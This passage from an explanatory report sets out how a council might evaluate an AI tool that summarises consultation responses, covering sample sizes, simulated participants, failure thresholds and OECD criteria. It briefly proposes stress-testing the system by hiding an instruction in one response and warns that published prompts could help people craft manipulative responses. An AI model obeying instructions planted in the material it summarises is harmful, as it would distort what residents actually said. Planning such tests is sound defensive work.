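4. Fix the measures and the results that would count as failure.
5. Run the test.
6. Publish the results.
7. Decide whether to use the system.

The first four steps have to come before anyone sees a result, because an evaluator who picks the measure afterwards can nearly always find one on which the system did well.

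### The claim and the comparisons

The claim "our summaries are fair" is too vague to test. For the high street consultation, the council might claim that when its tool condenses up to 3,000 responses into 500 words, opponents of a proposal will find their views represented just as well as supporters find theirs. A result can contradict this claim because it specifies a task, a limit and two groups.

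The intended use determines how strict the test should be, since councillors who read only the summary can't notice what it leaves out.

Three comparisons answer different questions:

- **A trained human** does the same job with the same word limit, and the evaluator records the hours it takes. This shows whether the council should use the system instead of its own staff. The Habermas Machine experiments can't answer this, because their human mediators were amateurs.
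- **A simply prompted model** gets all the contributions and a short instruction. If it does as well, the council doesn't need the more elaborate system.
- **No mediation** means that people get the same information, time and survey but no AI-written text. This shows how far opinions and satisfaction would have moved anyway. For a summary, the equivalent is to give officials a table of counts and a random selection of responses.

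Raters should judge a text's quality without knowing who wrote it, but they should be told before judging whether they accept the process, because they will know in real use.

### How many people the test needs

The raters should be people who contributed to the consultation. Contributors who distrust AI or struggle with written English are easy to miss, so recruitment needs a target for each group. Participants can also help decide what to measure. Healthy Democracy, an American non-profit, sets up small committees of participants to design their own evaluation procedures. The OECD reports that participants have chosen daily feedback forms and an extensive survey of their fellow participants.

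Suppose 15% of contributors oppose the closure, and the council wants to detect a gap of 0.05 in representativeness between them and everyone else. Raters use a five-point form, which the evaluator converts so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, or one point on the form, the gap is a fifth of a point. The total number of raters is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ² / δ²) × (1/p + 1/(1 − p))

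where σ is the standard deviation, δ is the gap and p is the minority's share. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The result is about 1,540 people, of whom 231 belong to the minority. The minority's small size accounts for much of that total. If the council invited equal numbers from each side, 393 of each would be enough, or 786 in all.

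The test needs more people if they rate in groups, because members of the same group share a discussion and tend to give similar ratings. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.1 between members' ratings, the total rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, to about 2,150. This total is conservative when groups contain both supporters and opponents, because a bad session lowers both sides' ratings and much of the effect cancels out of the gap between them. The full factor applies when supporters and opponents sit in separate groups, or when the evaluator assigns whole groups to different systems and compares the systems' average scores.

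The table applies the same assumptions to some of the larger studies of AI-assisted deliberation. It shows the smallest gap each study could have detected with 80% power if 15% of its raters had been in the minority and each rater had given one rating outside a group.

| Study | Raters | Smallest detectable gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habermas Machine, virtual assembly | 200 | 0.14 |
| Habermas Machine against human mediators | About 360 | 0.10 |
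| Habermas Machine, three main cohorts | 1,692 | 0.05 |
| DeliberationBank | 4,500 | 0.03 |

Many of the other studies had fewer than 200 participants and would have missed any gap smaller than about half a point on the form. Comparing two systems is harder still. An evaluator would need about 6,200 people to show that one system's gap is 0.05 larger than another's if each person rated only one system, and fewer if everyone rated both.

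Few councils could recruit 1,540 raters for one consultation. Ten councils that use the same tool could each recruit 154 and pool the results, or the supplier could pay for one large independent test. Each council would then only need to run a smaller check that its own consultation isn't unusual.

### Can simulated participants replace people?

A language model could simulate 1,540 residents in an afternoon for very little money, and some early results made this look promising. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two studies of digital twins, which are models given enough information about a particular person to answer on their behalf. In one, researchers built twins from interviews with over 1,000 people. On a long-running American survey, the twins matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers when asked again. In the other study, twins matched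 people's answers 72% of the time, which was 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own.

These figures are averages, and models do worse for some groups. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, asked three leading models to answer as members of various demographic groups and compared the results with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models understated the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and different models distorted the same group's answers in different directions.

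*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, Pew Research Center, 2026) found that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), found that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

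These errors rule out simulated raters for the council's main test. The council wants to measure a gap between two groups, and the errors could create or erase a gap of 0.05. A common way of validating simulated respondents wouldn't reveal this problem. It checks whether a model reproduces known links between people's characteristics and their answers, but a model can pass by answering from the group label alone (*Necessary for What?*, 2026). A simulated shopkeeper might then object to the closure because shopkeepers usually do, regardless of what the real shopkeeper wrote.

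#### Simulated groups and real ones

Simulating a discussion is harder than simulating a survey answer. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 real group discussions with AI agents. The groups had worked on the Wason card task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent began with the answer one participant had given before the discussion.

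About 20% of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always did, so the fairest comparison covers the 45 groups in which every person posted. People reached full agreement in 51% of these groups. The agents reached it in 85% of cases using a DeepSeek model's chat mode and in 96% using its reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a second method using 98 groups gave almost the same difference. Qwen3-14B, a model from another company, also agreed too often.

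The agents' agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Shao also replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words, so that the model couldn't just recall the answer to a famous puzzle. In reasoning mode, 99% of groups then agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

The result may not carry over to a dispute about a high street, which has no correct answer. Shao also tried a classroom discussion of the ethics of AI in hiring, where the error went the other way and the agents changed their opinions less than people did. With only five groups and 20 people, this test proves little, but it is a reason not to correct simulated agreement by a fixed amount, since the error might change direction on the next question.

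*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated deliberation with a real deliberative poll. It concludes that a simulation can meet some of these criteria and fail others: the exchange looks like deliberation, the agents' opinions match the population's, and agents change position because of what others said. A realistic transcript is therefore not a good reason to trust a simulation.

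#### Models that judge their own edits

*Can AI Debias the News?* is good evidence against asking a model to remove slant from summaries and then testing the result on simulated readers. In its first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotive words in ten headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, with milder synonyms. Among 176 Republican readers, perceived bias fell by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, indistinguishable from zero. When o3-mini simulated the same readers, perceived bias fell by 0.44 points. Five other models also predicted significant improvements on all four outcomes, but the human readers showed none of them.

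The second experiment changed how the headlines framed each issue, and this did reduce perceived bias among real conservatives, by 0.34 points. Among o3-mini's simulated conservatives, the fall was 0.96 points. Three of the six models also wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to the changes. Simulated readers could therefore have led an editor to publish a useless change or reject a harmless one.

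These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may predict people better. A team that wants to rely on a model should first test its predictions against people's responses on the same kind of task.

#### Where simulation can still help

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) proposes judging a model by how far its predictions reduce the number of people needed for a valid answer to a question chosen in advance, which is a more useful standard than resemblance.

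The model can predict every contributor's rating, and the council can then collect real ratings from a random sample in each group and correct the predictions by the average error in that sample. This reduces the number of real ratings needed by at most roughly the square of the correlation between predicted and real ratings. DeliberationBank's model judge had an average correlation of 0.48, which could reduce the number of people needed by at most 23%, from 1,540 to about 1,185. Its correlation for representativeness on unfamiliar questions was only 0.20, which would reduce the number by at most 4%.

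Made-up contributions are more useful for finding faults, because they don't have to realistically represent people for this purpose. Before inviting any residents, the council can feed the system 1,000 invented responses and check that it loses none of them. It can also hide an instruction in one response, or simulate a letter-writing campaign, to see how the system handles it.

### Measures and failure thresholds

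The evaluator needs at least one measure for each way the system could fail the people it is meant to serve. The thresholds below are examples for the high street summary, and a council should set its own according to how much harm each error would do.

| Measure | The system fails if |
| --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | More than 2% of claims could be unsupported |
| Representativeness | The gap between opponents and supporters could exceed 0.05 |
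| Partisan slant | The average lean in the swap test could exceed five percentage points |
| Acceptance | Opponents' trust could be more than a quarter of a point lower than with an official's summary |

A small study may find no significant gap because it has too few people, so the threshold should apply to the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval and not to the estimate itself. With 1,540 raters, the interval for representativeness extends 0.035 either side of the estimate. An estimated gap of 0.02 would fail a threshold of 0.05, because the true gap could be as large as 0.055. The estimate would have to be below 0.015 to pass, and a system with no true gap would pass about four times in five.

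Requiring a pass on every measure makes good systems fail more often. If a faultless system has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has a 41% chance of passing all four. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using a larger sample or fewer decisive measures, chosen in advance.

Some researchers use a ratio as the threshold. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* compares how accurately models imitate different groups and treats a ratio below four-fifths as a failure. Every model failed for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. The same rule would be lenient for a summary. If supporters' average score was 0.70, opponents' could be as low as 0.56 and still pass, though that gap is almost three times the one in the table.

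The council also has to decide whether a threshold is absolute or relative to current practice. Suppose the AI summary has a gap of 0.06 and the official's own summary has a gap of 0.10. The system fails an absolute limit of 0.05, but opponents would be worse off with the official's summary. Either rule is defensible if the council chooses it before seeing the results.

Rules for missing data also need to be set in advance. The rate of full agreement in the same set of human discussions ranged from 24% to 57%, depending on how Shao counted people who had stayed silent or never submitted an answer. An evaluator who can choose how to count residents who don't return the form could change the result in a similar way.

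### Running the test and publishing it

The evaluator can register the plan publicly before collecting data, as both Shao and *Can AI Debias the News?* did. The headline study also used a simulation to calculate that it needed 170 people, recruited 179, and excluded three under a preregistered rule.

Developers shouldn't adjust the system on the material used to test it. Shao tuned the simulation on 400 discussions and held back another 100 for the test. A supplier can likewise develop its prompts on some past consultations while an outsider holds back others for testing. The OECD counts evaluators as independent only if they have no stake in the policy and took no part in designing or running the process. By that standard, the published evaluations of Consult and CAT were not independent.

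Some participants in online panels may now have an AI agent fill in the survey. The headline study accepted only people with a long record of approved work, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. A council that surveys its own contributors can offer a paper form or a telephone call instead.

Once the consultation closes, the council should publish:

- the prompts, the exact model version, the settings and any voting rule;
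- links from each claim to the responses it came from;
- the number of people on each side, and the main arguments of those who disagreed with the majority;
- a named person to whom contributors can complain, a deadline for replies, and a log of what happened to each complaint;
- the evaluation plan and all the results, including failures.

Publishing the full prompts earlier could help someone write a response that manipulates the model. Links to the original responses can also expose people, because in a small town a detail such as a mother who can't walk to the chemist may identify the contributor. The council can give independent checkers the full responses and publish only shortened extracts. The absence of complaints is reassuring only if contributors saw the summary and knew they could object to it.

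The council should also keep every text the system produced. A supplier can change a model it hosts, as Shao warns, so running the same prompt a year later may give a different result. Even an unchanged model can word its answer differently each time.

### Deciding, and testing again

The council can approve a system for some tasks only. If the system sorts responses accurately but its drafts underrepresent opponents, the council can use it for sorting and have an official write the report. An inconclusive result doesn't count as a pass, but it may justify a limited trial in which officials still read every response.

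An evaluation result applies only to the version tested. Changing the model, prompt, voting rule, kind of question or language requires a new test. This includes upgrading to a larger model, because larger models weren't reliably better on DeliberationBank or in news summaries.

Retesting takes less work if the council keeps a fixed set of past responses with labels that people have checked. It can run the old and new versions on this set and ask checkers to compare the results without knowing which version produced them. If the new version does worse on any measure, or the old version only narrowly passed its last test, the council should repeat the full test with contributors. It should regularly add new consultations to the set, because developers may tune a system to familiar ones and published responses can end up in a model's training data.

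Correcting one fault can introduce another. When raters compared the original headlines with versions with milder words, they reported a changed factual claim in 24% of their judgments. For the reframed headlines, which were the ones that worked, the figure was 38%. A team that rewrites its prompt to remove a slant should therefore repeat the faithfulness check.

Between full tests, officials can check a random sample of claims in each consultation and track complaints by group. They can also record how often they departed from the summary, and why.

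### What the OECD's guidelines cover and what they lack

The OECD's criteria ask evaluators to judge whether organisers designed a deliberative process fairly, what members experienced, and whether the recommendations had any influence. Several criteria suit AI systems well. Online tools should be neutral, and outsiders should be able to audit their results. Members should have the final say over the wording of their recommendations and be free to add a minority report. The public authority should respond to the recommendations and report regularly on its progress with those it accepts.

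However, the guidelines date from 2021, and their criteria do not cover language models. They also define evaluation as taking place during or after a process. That makes sense for a one-off assembly, but a faulty summariser could affect hundreds of consultations before anyone compared their evaluations. The table lists some suggested additions.

| OECD criterion | What an AI system also needs |
| --- | --- |
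| Online tools are neutral and open to audit | A record of prompts and model versions, and tests with shuffled and swapped contributions |
| Facilitation is neutral | A measure of slant in the text, because an observer can't see what a model left out |
| Members control the final wording | A way for consultation respondents, who never vote on the summary, to correct it |
| The report includes minority views | A representativeness score for each minority, with its definition |
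| All members feel heard | A comparison with a process that doesn't use AI |
| Evaluation during or after the process | A test before first use and after each change |

Reboot Democracy proposes five standards for governments that use AI to listen to the public. Governments should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, make conclusions traceable to the evidence, let people contest how they are represented, and connect what they hear to real decisions. The OECD's criteria are strong on the connection to decisions and partly cover disagreement. They are weakest on faithfulness and traceability, perhaps because members of an assembly usually approve their own report, whereas thousands of people who answer a consultation have to trust a text they didn't write.
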